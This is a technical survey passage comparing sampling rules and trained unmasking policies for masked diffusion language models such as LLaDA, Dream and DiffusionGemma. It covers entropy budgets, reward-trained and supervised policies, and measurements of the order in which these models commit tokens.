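The proof uses the entropies of the true distribution q, but the sampler can only compute those of the network's predictions. Suppose the network gives a token a probability of 0.99 where the true value is 0.80. The sampler counts 0.056 nats against the budget for a blank whose real entropy is 0.50. Ben-Hamu and colleagues assume that sorting by the error proxy puts accurate predictions first, where the two entropies are close, but the proxy is computed from the same prediction as the entropy. An overconfident prediction is therefore sorted early and uses little of the budget, so the rule does not protect against the kind of overconfidence that Kasa and colleagues reported on MBPP.

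The budget also applies to each pass separately, so a response that takes 25 passes at γ = 0.1 may accumulate up to 2.5 nats of joint dependence error, even if the network's predictions are perfect.

The bound describes a sampler that draws tokens at random from the predictions. In their experiments, Ben-Hamu and colleagues always took the most probable token because they had found that random draws did not help LLaDA. The analysis therefore motivates the rule they tested but doesn't guarantee that rule's output. Fast-dLLM's theorem, by contrast, is strongest when the sampler takes the most probable token.

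### How much faster EB-Sampler is

On MBPP, the base version of Dream solved 58.8% of the tasks in 101.7 passes when it committed one token per pass. With EB-Sampler at γ = 0.1, it solved 58% in 25.5 passes. Passes are counted only until the response has reached its closing marker and no blanks remain before it.

The speedup depends heavily on where the counting stops. Over the full canvas of 512 positions, the baseline takes 512 passes and the entropy-budget sampler takes 85.3, a factor of 6. But the responses were only about 50 tokens long, so most of the baseline's passes went into text after the closing marker, where Dream readily repeats the prompt's instructions. Even the count of 101.7 includes many passes spent on that text, because Dream often wrote beyond the marker before finishing the response. Ben-Hamu and colleagues therefore repeated the test in blocks of 64, which keep the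 sampler from unmasking tokens far ahead. They consider a speedup of 2 to 3 times a fairer estimate than 6.

| Base model and benchmark (blocks of 64) | One token per pass | EB-Sampler, γ = 0.1 | Reduction in passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, MBPP | 58.8% in 64.6 | 58.6% in 21.2 | 3.1× |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 39.4% in 73.3 | 38.8% in 33.2 | 2.2× |
| Dream, GSM8K | 74.9% in 95.2 | 75.4% in 35.6 | 2.7× |
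| LLaDA, GSM8K | 72.0% in 93.6 | 72.7% in 45.3 | 2.1× |

Confidence was usually the best proxy for LLaDA and entropy for Dream, while margin mostly gave lower accuracy. Two records labeled "EB-Sampler" may therefore come from different sorting rules.

Ben-Hamu and colleagues also trained small networks to solve puzzles, where one wrong token makes the whole solution wrong. On mazes of 10 by 10 cells, EB-Sampler kept most of its accuracy down to about 5 passes, while samplers with a fixed batch size were already losing accuracy at about 10. On Sudoku grids of 89 tokens, it kept almost full accuracy at 10 to 15 passes.

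### A budget for the blanks to the left

EB-Sampler adds up the uncertainty of the tokens it is about to commit. In *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose RPD, a sampler that instead adds up the uncertainty of the tokens it leaves uncommitted. They argue, for example, that a sampler shouldn't commit a total while the amounts it depends on are still blank, however confident the network is about the total.

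RPD works on the whole canvas without dividing it into blocks. After each pass, it selects as candidates all predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, plus those between 0.6 and 0.9 that have been stable across the network's last layers. It then scans the candidates from left to right. For each one, it sums the entropies of all earlier positions that are still blank, excluding those it has just decided to fill, and commits the candidate if the sum is at most 4 nats. If no candidate passes, it commits the most confident prediction among the first 32 blanks.

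The two budgets can lead to different choices from the same predictions. In this invented example, EB-Sampler sorts by confidence over the whole canvas, and all three confident predictions qualify as RPD candidates.

| Blank, in text order | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.199 | 2.5 | 0.135 | 2.0 | 0.056 |
| Entropy of earlier positions left blank | 0 | not a candidate | 2.5 | not a candidate | 4.5 |
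| RPD, budget 4 | commit | wait | commit | wait | wait |
| EB-Sampler, γ = 0.1 | wait | wait | commit | wait | commit |

EB-Sampler commits E because it is the most certain token. RPD holds E back because B and D are undecided.

He et al. tested the idea behind the entropy budget on 2,000 arithmetic solutions. They hid the final answer and 4, 8, 16 or 32 digits of the preceding working, using 16 different patterns of hidden digits for each count. The network then predicted the answer in one pass. For each problem and count, they compared the five patterns with the lowest total entropy in the working with the five with the highest. The error rate was 17 to 30 percentage points higher for the high-entropy patterns. For LLaDA with 32 hidden digits, it rose from 10.5% to 39.0%. This doesn't establish that uncertainty caused the extra errors, because the high-entropy patterns may simply have hidden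 more useful digits.

The budget serves the same purpose as blocks in other samplers. On GSM8K, LLaDA scored 54.6% when the sampler committed every prediction with confidence above 0.9, anywhere on the canvas. The score rose to 76.4% with blocks of 32 tokens, and to 78.9% with the upstream budget and no blocks.

RPD commits text roughly from left to right, and He and colleagues describe this order as respecting dependencies. But the rule counts all uncertain blanks to the left of a candidate, whether or not the candidate depends on them, and ignores everything to the right. The budget would hardly delay an answer at the start of a response, even if the justification after it were still blank. The left-to-right order in an RPD record is largely a consequence of the rule, as it is with blocks.

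### A direct comparison

He and colleagues ran several samplers with the same prompts, a canvas of 256 positions and no cache. Fast-dLLM and EB-Sampler worked in blocks of 32, with a threshold of 0.9 and γ = 0.1. RPD-block is a variant that keeps the blocks and drops the upstream budget. These are the results for LLaDA-8B-Instruct on GSM8K:

| Sampler | Accuracy | Passes | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
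| One token per pass | 76.50% | 256 | 10.5 |
| Fast-dLLM | 76.35% | 77 | 35.6 |
| EB-Sampler | 79.15% | 89 | 30.7 |
| RPD | 78.85% | 72 | 35.3 |
| RPD-block | 75.74% | 69 | 38.6 |

EB-Sampler scored 2.65 points higher than the sampler that filled one blank at a time. That baseline has no joint dependence error, so committing tokens together can't have removed any. If the gain is more than chance, it probably comes from EB-Sampler filling the blanks in an order that lowered model error.

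Across two models and four benchmarks, EB-Sampler was more accurate than Fast-dLLM in only three of eight cases, all with LLaDA, and it took more passes in all eight. He and colleagues credit RPD with the highest throughput in every case, which is true only if the faster of its two variants is counted each time. On GSM8K with LLaDA, the full version of RPD was slightly slower than Fast-dLLM but scored 2.5 points higher.

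### How many tokens a sampler can safely commit at once

These experiments show how specific rules perform with specific networks. Other work studies the minimum number of passes any sampler would need if every individual prediction were perfect and the only error came from treating tokens committed in the same pass as independent.

Chen, Cong and Li (2025), in *Optimal inference schedules for masked diffusion models*, solved the problem for samplers that fix their batch sizes in advance and choose positions at random. Their solution uses an information curve, Z(j), which is the average amount by which j − 1 randomly chosen visible tokens reduce the entropy of a blank. The curve starts at zero and never falls, since more context can't make a blank less predictable on average.

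When a batch starts with j − 1 visible tokens, every token in it gets only Z(j) of information from its context. The error of a schedule is the total extra information that tokens would have received if they had been filled one at a time. Suppose a text has four positions and the curve is 0, 2, 4 and 4 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats). Two batches of two lose 2 bits, because the second token misses the 2 bits that the first would have provided. One token followed by three loses 4 bits, and three followed by one loses 6. Batches of one, one and two lose nothing. The best schedule uses smaller batches where the curve is steeper.

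In practice nobody knows the curve, and Chen, Cong and Li prove that a sampler can't always discover it in time. In their hard case, the text is either completely random or a codeword from an error-correcting code. Any small enough set of codeword tokens looks random, so the predictions are the same in both cases until enough tokens are visible to determine all the others. No single sampler can handle both cases accurately with a number of passes that grows more slowly than the length of the text, even if it chooses its batches as it goes. This also limits what confidence and entropy can reveal about whether a batch is safe.

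Real text has more structure than a random code. Cai and Li (2026), in *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models*, analyzed an entropy budget close to that of EB-Sampler. Their version goes through the blanks in random order instead of sorting them, and ends the batch with the token that takes the summed entropy over the budget. Let H be the entropy of the text as a whole, L its length and ε the permitted KL error. With a budget of ε / (4(log₂ L + 1)), the expected number of passes is at most

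4(H/ε + 1)(log₂ L + 1) + 1.

Apart from the logarithm, the number of passes depends on the text's uncertainty, not its length. The sampler doesn't need to know H in advance. Nearly predetermined text takes few passes, which fits the intuition behind EB-Sampler.

The constants are too large for the bound to be very informative on ordinary canvases. For L = 256, it guarantees fewer than 256 passes only if H is less than about six times ε. Cai and Li also analyze a rule that limits each token's entropy and the batch size. They prove a bound of 2√(HL/ε) + 1 passes for this rule and conclude that the summed budget is more efficient. This is true for long texts with low entropy, but on a canvas of 256 with H = 4ε, the bound is 181 passes for the summed budget and 65 for the per-token limit. These are only upper bounds, so they don't show which rule would be faster in practice.

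Entropy can also be a poor guide to the number of passes a text requires. One pass is enough to generate 256 independent coin flips without error, because no flip depends on another. But each flip has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so EB-Sampler with γ = 0.1 would fill them one at a time. Its bound uses only the entropy of each token, so it is the same whether or not the tokens depend on one another.

*Serial Depth of Adaptive Parallel Sampling* (Wen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. It defines serial depth as the smallest average number of passes in which any deterministic sampler, including one that adapts to the tokens already written, can stay within a given error. This depth is determined by how the tokens depend on one another, not by their entropy. For a text of length n, it ranges from about log log n to a fixed fraction of n.

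In a chain of binary tokens whose dependence fades with distance, the best schedule first fills widely spaced positions, which are nearly independent of one another. It then fills the middle of every gap at once, and repeats this until no gaps remain. This takes log₂ log₂ n passes plus a constant, and log₂ log₂ n is 3 when n is 256. A sampler that chooses positions by confidence and breaks ties from the left needs a number of passes proportional to n. The most predictable blank is next to a token already filled in, so the sampler moves along the chain, and its next candidates are the neighbors that depend on each other most. Chen, Fang and colleagues saw confidence spread from existing text in a similar way in LLaDA.

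Wen and colleagues also tried a spaced schedule on two trained models and five kinds of text. It gave held-out text a higher average log-likelihood in five passes than random selection did in eight. Random selection is a weak baseline, so the result doesn't show that spacing would beat an entropy budget in practice.

None of these guarantees handles the errors of real networks well. According to *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing* (2026), earlier results either assume perfect predictions or leave as an unknown the network's error on the partly filled texts it receives during generation. That error matters because the sampler's own rule determines which of these texts the network has to complete, whereas training selects them at random.

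### The sampler in DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma uses the entropy budget in a different kind of loop, because its canvas has no mask symbols and no acceptance is final. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives the algorithm for a canvas of 256 positions and at most 48 passes:

1. The network predicts a token for all 256 positions. The sampler sharpens the predictions with a temperature that falls steadily from 0.8 toward 0.4 over the 48 passes.
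2. If the canvas meets the stopping test, the sampler returns the most probable token at every position and ends.
3. Otherwise it draws a token at every position from the sharpened predictions and sorts the positions by entropy, lowest first.
4. It accepts the largest leading set whose summed entropy, without the last and highest term, is at most 0.1 nats.
5. It fills every other position with a token drawn uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary, and runs the network again.

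The algorithm applies the 0.1 limit to the batch as a whole, although the report's list of settings calls it a token selection threshold, which sounds like a limit on each token. The code documentation, Hugging Face's *DiffusionGemma* (2026), gives the same formula as EB-Sampler, the sum of the entropies minus the largest. Google describes the setting as a bound on the mutual information of the selected tokens. A limit of 0.1 per token would allow a full canvas to contain 25.6 nats of entropy.

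Google confirms that rejected positions are refilled with random tokens, and so does *DiffusionGemma* (2026), a description from the team behind vLLM, a widely used serving program. These tokens are not marked as placeholders in the canvas, so the network has to tell them from accepted tokens by context and by the vectors it carries over from its previous predictions.

An accepted position counts against the budget again in every later pass, unlike a committed token in LLaDA. To accept 200 positions at once, the sampler needs an average entropy of about 0.0005 nats at the first 199. An accepted position can also lose its acceptance because other positions have become more certain. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) reports 4,524 such reversals in 600 generations.

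The sampler also influences the order of commitment through its temperature. If the network gives one token at a position a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. Sharpening reduces this to 0.23 nats at the first pass and 0.18 at the twelfth, so accepting the position later uses less of the entropy budget, even if the network's prediction never changes. A canvas that finishes in the average 12 passes never reaches a temperature below 0.7.

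Training affects how many tokens fit in the entropy budget. After the first stage of training, DiffusionGemma produced about 5 tokens per pass. A second stage rewarded good responses and trained the model to reach them in fewer passes, which lowered the entropy of its predictions and raised its output to nearly 20 tokens per pass. However, entropy could also be low when the text was bad. With the 48-pass limit, the first-stage model often got stuck repeating the same tokens. Its entropy collapsed in these loops, and the sampler stopped early with bad text.

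The finished model generates about 1,480 tokens per second on one H100 graphics card, compared with 303 for Gemma 4 using its own method of drafting several tokens ahead. With reasoning switched on, it scores 96.3% on GSM8K, close to Gemma 4's 96.7%. On the harder problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, it scores 69.1%, compared with 88.3% for Gemma 4.

The entropy budget does not apply to the last step. The stopping test allows an average entropy of 0.005 nats per position, or 1.28 nats over the whole canvas, more than twelve times the budget for accepting tokens. When the test passes, the sampler returns the top prediction at all 256 positions, including any it would have rejected. The finished text may therefore contain tokens that were never accepted, and a log of acceptances would omit them.

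## Training a policy to choose which tokens to commit

Researchers wrote the confidence threshold and the entropy budget by hand. An unmasking policy is a small network trained to choose which blanks to commit after each forward pass of the language model. The language model usually stays unchanged. Some policies learn through reinforcement learning, with a reward for producing correct responses quickly. Others learn from labels that mark which predictions in a completed run the sampler could have committed sooner.

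### Learning from a reward

Jazbec and colleagues, working at Apple, describe generation as a decision process:

- The environment is the frozen language model.
- The state is the prompt and the partly filled canvas.
- The action is a yes or no for each blank.
- The reward comes once, when the canvas is full.

Their policy is a single-layer transformer with about 300,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion for LLaDA. Its inputs are the confidence at each position, a marker showing which positions are still blank, and the pass number, but not the tokens themselves. It outputs a probability for each blank, and the sampler randomly decides whether to commit the blank with that probability. If no blank is selected, the sampler commits the one with the highest probability.

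The commitment record depends partly on chance because of the random draws. Suppose the policy gives a blank a probability of 0.3 in several consecutive passes. The sampler has a 30% chance of filling it on the first pass, and a 34% chance of leaving it blank after three. With blocks of 32 tokens, Jazbec and colleagues sharpen the probabilities, which turns 0.3 into 0.16 and 0.7 into 0.84, but some randomness remains. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different records, even though the language model always writes its top prediction.

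The reward for a response that takes n passes, out of a maximum of 256, is

correctness × (1 − n/256)^α

In the simplest case, correctness is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The exponent α sets how much speed matters. Suppose a policy can solve either 77% of problems in 50 passes or 35% in 10. With α = 1, the average reward is 0.62 for the slow option and 0.34 for the fast one. With α = 10, it is 0.09 for the slow option and 0.23 for the fast one, so training favors the fast option even though it solves fewer than half as many problems.

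Jazbec and colleagues train the policy with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same problem. The sampler generates eight responses per problem, which differ only because of the policy's random draws. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. GRPO makes every choice in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on the size of each update. All the choices in a response share the same advantage, including those that made no difference to the answer.

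### Why an additive speed reward failed

A simpler reward, correctness − α × n/256, subtracts a penalty for time. When Jazbec and colleagues tried it with α = 1, the policy collapsed into committing every token at once. An untrained policy often gets all eight responses wrong, but the additive reward still ranks them by speed. If two wrong responses take 64 and 192 passes, their rewards are −0.25 and −0.75 and their advantages are +0.25 and −0.25, so the algorithm reinforces the faster one. The multiplicative reward gives both responses zero, so neither has an advantage and the policy learns nothing from them.

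The fallback commit caused a similar problem, so it is used only after training. During training, the policy can commit nothing for many passes, but then it runs out of time with blanks left in its response and gets little or no reward.

### What the trained policy achieves

Jazbec and colleagues trained one policy for each of five values of α, on about 15,000 problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. They also trained a separate set of policies without blocks. The table compares the results on GSM8K with those of Fast-dLLM runs that took a similar number of passes. All runs used LLaDA and a canvas of 256 positions.

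| Setting | Trained policy | Fast-dLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 32 | 80.0% in 82.7 passes | 79.7% in 82.2 |
| Blocks of 32 | 76.6% in 50.7 | 76.6% in 51.9 |
| Blocks of 32 | 35.2% in 10.3 | 17.5% in 10.6 |
| No blocks | 61.8% in 93.3 | 33.0% in 91.8 |
| No blocks | 56.1% in 50.5 | 35.9% in 44.5 |
| No blocks | 48.3% in 13.0 | 19.6% in 11.0 |

With blocks, the policy matches the threshold rule except at very high speed, where both are inaccurate. Jazbec and colleagues suggest that the threshold rule may be close to optimal when blocks already restrict the order. Without blocks, the policy reaches about 50% accuracy in about 12 passes, while no hand-written rule they tested exceeds 30% at that speed, with or without blocks. Much of this advantage comes from avoiding the early padding that misleads confidence-based samplers on LLaDA. But when passes are plentiful, a policy without blocks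 is much less accurate than one with blocks.

To close that gap, they added one Fast-dLLM run with blocks of 32 to every training group, a method they call expert steering. If the policy's own responses are worse than that run, the run has a positive advantage and the policy moves toward it. Without blocks, the resulting policy scored 77.2% in 70.5 passes, and it learned to fill the canvas roughly from left to right. But its training was less stable, and several values of α produced nearly identical policies.

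Speed is hard to control through the training setting α. Policies trained with α between 4 and 10 behaved like either the one at α = 3 or the one at α = 10, and two training runs with the same α could differ in speed and accuracy. Jazbec and colleagues had better results multiplying the policy's probabilities by a constant after training, an idea they took from dUltra, another reinforcement learning method.

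A policy trained on LLaDA worked nearly as well as Fast-dLLM when applied to Dream, except at α = 10. The policies trained without blocks also kept their accuracy on a canvas twice as long. But the policies trained on mathematics did worse than Fast-dLLM on code, especially on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. New policies trained on 10,000 programming tasks narrowed the gap. Since the policy takes no tokens as input, the failure means that confidence patterns differ between mathematics and code in ways that matter for choosing an order.

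### Learning from finished runs

Training a supervised policy requires a label for each prediction. Usually, a prediction is labeled safe to commit if it matches the token at the same position in the finished text.

Bao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Parallel*, first tested this idea with an oracle. They ran LLaDA in the ordinary way, then ran it again on the same prompt, committing each token as soon as the prediction matched the first run's finished response. On 100 GSM8K problems, the second run was as accurate as the first and took a median of 2 passes per 32-token block instead of 32. The oracle needs the response in advance, so it can only serve as a training target. It also treats a token as correct if it matches LLaDA's earlier response, even when that response is wrong.

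Learn2PD trains a filter to imitate the oracle. The filter is a two-layer network with about 2,100 parameters for a block of 32 tokens. It receives the confidences in the block and estimates whether the current prediction at each position matches the finished text. The sampler commits the predictions that score above a threshold.

Bao and colleagues report that LLaDA ran 22.6 times faster on GSM8K without losing accuracy, but they used a canvas of 1,024 positions, most of which held padding. The filter alone made it 12.2 times faster, and the rest of the speedup came from a separate rule that stops generation after an end-of-text token. Sakurai, Xu and Yoon (2026), in *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?*, tested the filter on a canvas of 256 positions. It scored 76.9% in 61.2 passes, against 77.0% in 65.6 for Fast-dLLM. On canvases of ordinary size, the filter therefore saves only a few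 passes over a well-chosen threshold.

*The Path Matters* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceLock, which uses the same kind of label but a larger network and a different input. It receives compressed hidden states, the internal vectors that the language model computes for each position, from three late points in that model, along with the changes between them. A small transformer then scores every position and sets a threshold for the whole canvas, so the standard for committing a token can change from pass to pass. TraceLock uses a window that starts at the first remaining blank and moves with it, instead of fixed blocks.

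Sun and colleagues call a prediction "future-stable" if it matches the finished text, but the label depends on the prediction in only one pass. A prediction that matches in pass 5, changes in pass 8 and changes back in pass 12 would still count as stable in pass 5, before its position has settled. They acknowledge this, and also that the policy can inherit biases from the runs it learns from.

TraceLock's advantage over Fast-dLLM depends on the language model. On GSM8K, with a canvas of 256 tokens and a window or block of 64, TraceLock scored 80.0% on LLaDA in 145 passes, while Fast-dLLM scored 79.4% in 79 passes. On Dream, TraceLock scored 80.8% in 106 passes, while Fast-dLLM scored 79.9% in 197 passes. The Dream comparison may overstate TraceLock's advantage, because Sakurai and colleagues measured 82.1% in 96 passes for Fast-dLLM on Dream-7B-Instruct with blocks of 32.

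TraceLock lost less accuracy than Learn2PD when the block size changed. When Sun and colleagues moved the policies from blocks or windows of 32 tokens to ones of 64, on a canvas of 128, Learn2PD's accuracy on GSM8K with LLaDA fell from 74.8% to 64.4%, while TraceLock's fell from 74.9% to 73.0%.

### When a correct token comes too early

Learn2PD and TraceLock treat a token as safe to commit if it will appear in the finished text. Sakurai and colleagues call this label terminal agreement and argue that it marks too many tokens as safe, because committing even one of these tokens too early can change how the sampler fills the remaining blanks.

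Here is an invented example with three blanks. The reference run uses a confidence threshold of 0.9 and produces "not very good".

| Canvas before the pass | Blank 1 | Blank 2 | Blank 3 | Reference run commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| _ _ _ | not, 0.95 | so, 0.40 | good, 0.60 | not |
| not _ _ | filled | very, 0.92 | good, 0.70 | very |
| not very _ | filled | filled | good, 0.96 | good |

On the empty canvas, terminal agreement treats "not" and "good" as safe because both appear in the finished text. If the sampler commits both, the next canvas is "not _ good", which never occurred in the reference run. The network may still predict "so" for the gap, giving "not so good", which differs from the reference text even though both tokens committed early were correct by their labels.

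Sakurai and colleagues propose a stricter label, trajectory contraction, which accepts a group of commitments only if they lead directly to a canvas that the reference run reached later. The procedure compares the current predictions with each later canvas in the reference run. If they match at every position filled on that canvas, the sampler can jump straight to it. The label marks the positions in the longest such jump as safe and all others as unsafe.

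In the example, the only valid jump from the empty canvas is to "not _ _". Jumping further would write "so" where the reference run has "very". From "not _ _", both remaining predictions are correct, so the sampler can jump to the end and finish in two passes instead of three. Without an approximate cache, a sampler that makes a valid jump and then follows the reference rule always ends with the reference text. Computing the labels takes no extra forward passes, because the reference run already produced all the predictions.

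Sakurai and colleagues applied both labels to 9,169 LLaDA runs on GSM8K and MATH training problems. They generated the runs with Fast-dLLM at a threshold of 0.9 and kept only those with a correct final answer. Of the predictions labeled safe by terminal agreement, 28.7% failed the contraction test. At least one such prediction occurred on 56% of the canvases.

A failed test means that the commitment would depart from the path of the reference run, but the answer could still be right, and even the text could be unchanged. If the network had predicted "very" for the gap in "not _ good", the finished text would have been the same, but "good" would still have failed the test on the empty canvas. The 28.7% therefore measures departures from one order of commitment, and the share of early commitments that change the text could be much smaller.

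The stricter label, contraction, nevertheless produced better policies. Sakurai and colleagues trained otherwise identical policies on each label and counted the passes needed to reach 98% of the accuracy of filling one token at a time. On GSM8K, with both policies trained on every canvas of the reference runs, the best setting took 42.1 passes with contraction and 51.8 with terminal agreement. The advantage can reverse at the highest accuracies. On MATH-500, the terminal-agreement policy reached 39.4% in 88 passes, while the contraction policy never exceeded 38.0%.

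The choice of training canvases also matters. Learn2PD trains only on the canvases its oracle visits, and the oracle skips most of a run because it commits many tokens at once. With contraction labels, training only on the canvases the oracle visited left 34% of the reference canvases to train on. This made little difference on GSM8K, but on MBPP, which was outside the training data, the policy needed 64.8 passes instead of 48.6 to reach the 98% target.

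### Which inputs help

Earlier policies differed in size, labels and training data as well as in their inputs, so their results couldn't show which input worked best. Sakurai and colleagues compared four inputs and kept everything else fixed. The table gives the fewest passes at which each policy reached 98% of the reference accuracy.

| Input to the policy | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 52.9 | 58.8 |
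| Confidence and margin | 58.3 | 95.3 |
| Hidden states | 105.3 | not reached |
| Confidence and hidden states | 42.1 | 48.6 |

Hidden states work poorly as the policy's only input but help when combined with confidence. Sakurai and colleagues suspect that a small policy can't extract enough information from the 4,096 numbers that LLaDA computes for each position. The benefit of combining them with confidence shrinks at lower accuracy targets and varies between tasks.

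Jazbec and colleagues had found something similar with reinforcement learning. A policy of 300 million parameters that used only hidden states was less accurate and trained less stably than the small policy that used confidence. Giving the small policy the 50 highest probabilities at each position, instead of just the highest, didn't help.

Sun and colleagues replaced the confidences in a Learn2PD-style filter with hidden states and tested it on HumanEval with blocks of 64. The score rose from 32.9% to 46.9% on Dream and from 24.4% to 28.1% on LLaDA. But Fast-dLLM, which uses only a confidence threshold, scored 47.6% and 28.7% in the same setting. Hidden states improved a filter that had been using confidence badly, so confidence may still be the better single input.

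Sakurai and colleagues combined contraction labels with both inputs in a policy called OnTrack, which has 856,000 parameters. OnTrack needed 42.1 passes to reach the 98% target on GSM8K, compared with 61.2 for Learn2PD, 65.6 for Fast-dLLM and 66.8 for EB-Sampler. Its lead over EB-Sampler was within evaluation noise. On MATH-500 and HumanEval, OnTrack stayed just below the 98% target at every setting, while Fast-dLLM and EB-Sampler reached it with more passes. Running the policy adds at most about 10% to the time per pass, so it saves time overall if it cuts the number of passes by that share. OnTrack has not been compared directly with TraceLock or the reward-trained policy of Jazbec and colleagues, because neither group had released a trained version.

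### Other training signals

The policies so far choose both how many tokens to commit and which ones. Hong, An and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies*, trained one that commits a single token per pass, so it can improve only the order. They first checked how much a better order could help. On GSM8K, always committing the most confident token solved 68.4% of the problems. They then generated ten responses per problem, each time choosing at random among the five most confident blanks. At least one of the ten was correct for more than 92% of the problems. The language model always wrote its top prediction in the chosen blank, so the differences between responses came only from the order, although ten attempts will usually solve more problems than one.

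Hong and colleagues train the policy with GRPO and add a penalty for straying too far from a reference rule, such as committing the most confident token. They prove that, under idealized assumptions, the trained policy earns a higher reward than the reference and produces texts closer to the true distribution. In experiments, accuracy rose most on Sudoku, from 70.5% to 81.7%. It rose from 68.4% to 70.3% on GSM8K and from 27.2% to 28.4% on MATH-500, where committing by margin was equally accurate. They attribute the larger gain on Sudoku partly to its more regular structure, in which some cells constrain the rest of the grid more than others do.

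For the mathematics problems, the reward depends on both the correctness of the answer and the log probabilities that the language model gave its tokens, so the policy gains by finding orders in which the model is confident. On these problems, the policy is also limited to the five blanks where the model is most confident. An early commitment on GSM8K therefore indicates fairly high confidence relative to the other blanks. This isn't guaranteed on Sudoku, where the policy can choose any blank.

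*Where-to-Unmask* (Asano, Kozuno and colleagues, 2026) uses ground-truth text to guide the commitment order. DCoLT and DiFFPO, two reinforcement learning methods from 2025, train the language model and its sampler together. DCoLT learns which positions to fill, with a fixed number per pass, and DiFFPO learns a confidence threshold. A change in their commitment order could therefore come from the sampler, the model's new predictions, or both.

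### How to read a policy's choices

Under the threshold rule, a commitment that isn't a fallback means that the model's confidence reached a known value. We can't infer this from the commitments of a policy trained on reward, because its reward depends on the final answer and the number of passes. Such a policy may leave a near-certain token blank or commit a doubtful one if responses that did so scored well in training. Because GRPO gives every choice in a response the same credit, the policy may also learn habits that don't improve the reward.

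The policy by Jazbec and colleagues receives only the confidences, the locations of the blanks and the pass number. If these are the same for two canvases, it returns the same probabilities for both, even if one contains a recipe and the other a proof. Given a log of the confidences, the policy's choices therefore provide no further information about the language model, only about the policy's own learned tendencies and random draws. For example, the version trained with α = 10 typically commits the numerical answer last. Since the policy doesn't receive the tokens themselves, it must be responding to position, timing and the pattern of confidence.

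A policy that takes hidden states as input can make choices that reflect information the confidences lack. TraceLock might hold back a confident token because the hidden states contain a pattern that usually precedes a change. The commitment record shows only that the token was delayed, and finding the reason would require experiments on the policy itself.

Supervised labels make a commitment easier to interpret, because the policy is estimating whether a token fits a finished run. But contraction labels also reflect the order in which that run filled the blanks. In the three-word example, "good" is the top prediction from the first pass onward, but its first label is "unsafe" because the reference run filled the second blank before the third. OnTrack learns from hundreds of thousands of canvases labeled this way, all from Fast-dLLM. If its commitment order resembles Fast-dLLM's, that is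 not independent evidence that the language model settles its tokens in that order.

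## Measuring the commitment order in released models

Most released diffusion models use a fixed rule based on confidence or entropy, not a trained policy, to decide which tokens to commit. Three groups of researchers logged the order in which such models commit tokens, covering DiffusionGemma, a larger successor to LLaDA, and the original LLaDA and Dream. Their results depend heavily on how they treat tokens committed in the same step.

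### Kendall's tau and ties

The usual measure is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares every pair of tokens in a text. A pair is concordant if the sampler committed the left token in an earlier pass than the right one, discordant if it committed the right one earlier, and tied if both belong to the same batch. Write C, D and T for the numbers of concordant, discordant and tied pairs, and N for their total, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n tokens. The version called tau-b adjusts for ties:

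τ_b = (C − D) / √(N × (N − T))

A value of 1 means the sampler wrote one token at a time from left to right, and −1 means it wrote from right to left.

In the multiplication example, the sampler committed the five tokens of "12 × 4 = 48" after passes 1, 2, 2, 1 and 3. Of the ten pairs, six are concordant, two are tied, and two are discordant because the equals sign came before both "×" and "4". Tau-b is therefore 4/√80, or 0.45. Without the adjustment for ties, it would be 4/10, or 0.40.

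Tau-b only partly adjusts for ties. If a sampler works strictly from left to right but in batches, no pair is discordant and tau-b equals √(1 − T/N), which is only 0.71 when half the pairs are tied. Records with different batch sizes are easier to compare using the untied pairs alone. In the example, six of the eight untied pairs, or 75%, run from left to right.

An order can also be regular and still give a tau-b near zero, because the measure detects only a trend from one end of the text to the other. For example, a sampler might write all the brackets, quotation marks and field names of a JSON record (a common data format) and then fill in the values. The values are scattered through the text, so tau-b comes out close to zero.

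### How much order batching removes

A sampler that commits 200 tokens one at a time can do so in 200! different orders, so a record of the order can hold up to log₂(200!) ≈ 1,245 bits. If it commits them in eight batches of 25, the record no longer shows the order within each batch, which would take about 84 bits per batch to specify. That leaves 200!/(25!)⁸ possible records and a maximum of about 576 bits. Each token shares its batch with 24 of the other 199, so only 12% of token pairs are committed together, but the record loses more than half of its capacity.

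Uneven batches tie more pairs. One batch of 102 tokens and seven batches of 14 also fill 200 positions in eight passes, but they tie 29% of the pairs, and the commitment order can then carry at most 453 bits.

These figures are the maximum information a record can hold, and even a record that reaches the maximum may reveal nothing about the network. For example, if a sampler picks positions at random, the record holds all 1,245 bits, but they all come from the random number generator. The record holds no information if the sampler always writes from left to right, because the order is known in advance.

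### The order in DiffusionGemma

Engels and colleagues list as an open problem how often DiffusionGemma departs from left-to-right writing. Asaria and colleagues supplied measurements in June 2026. They attached a logger to the function that accepts tokens and recorded the first pass in which the sampler accepted each position and the entropy of the prediction at that moment. They ran 20 prompts for each of six types of task, with five random seeds per prompt, for a total of 600 generations. All order statistics exclude padding.

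The last two columns of this table are calculated from the averages in the study, so they are approximate.

| Task | Tau-b | New tokens per batch | Tied pairs | Highest possible tau-b with these ties | Untied pairs that run left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% | 0.85 | 80% |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% | 0.71 | 80% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% | 0.90 | 84% |
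| Factual questions | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% | 0.71 | 83% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% | 0.94 | 77% |
| JSON | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% | 0.53 | 46% |

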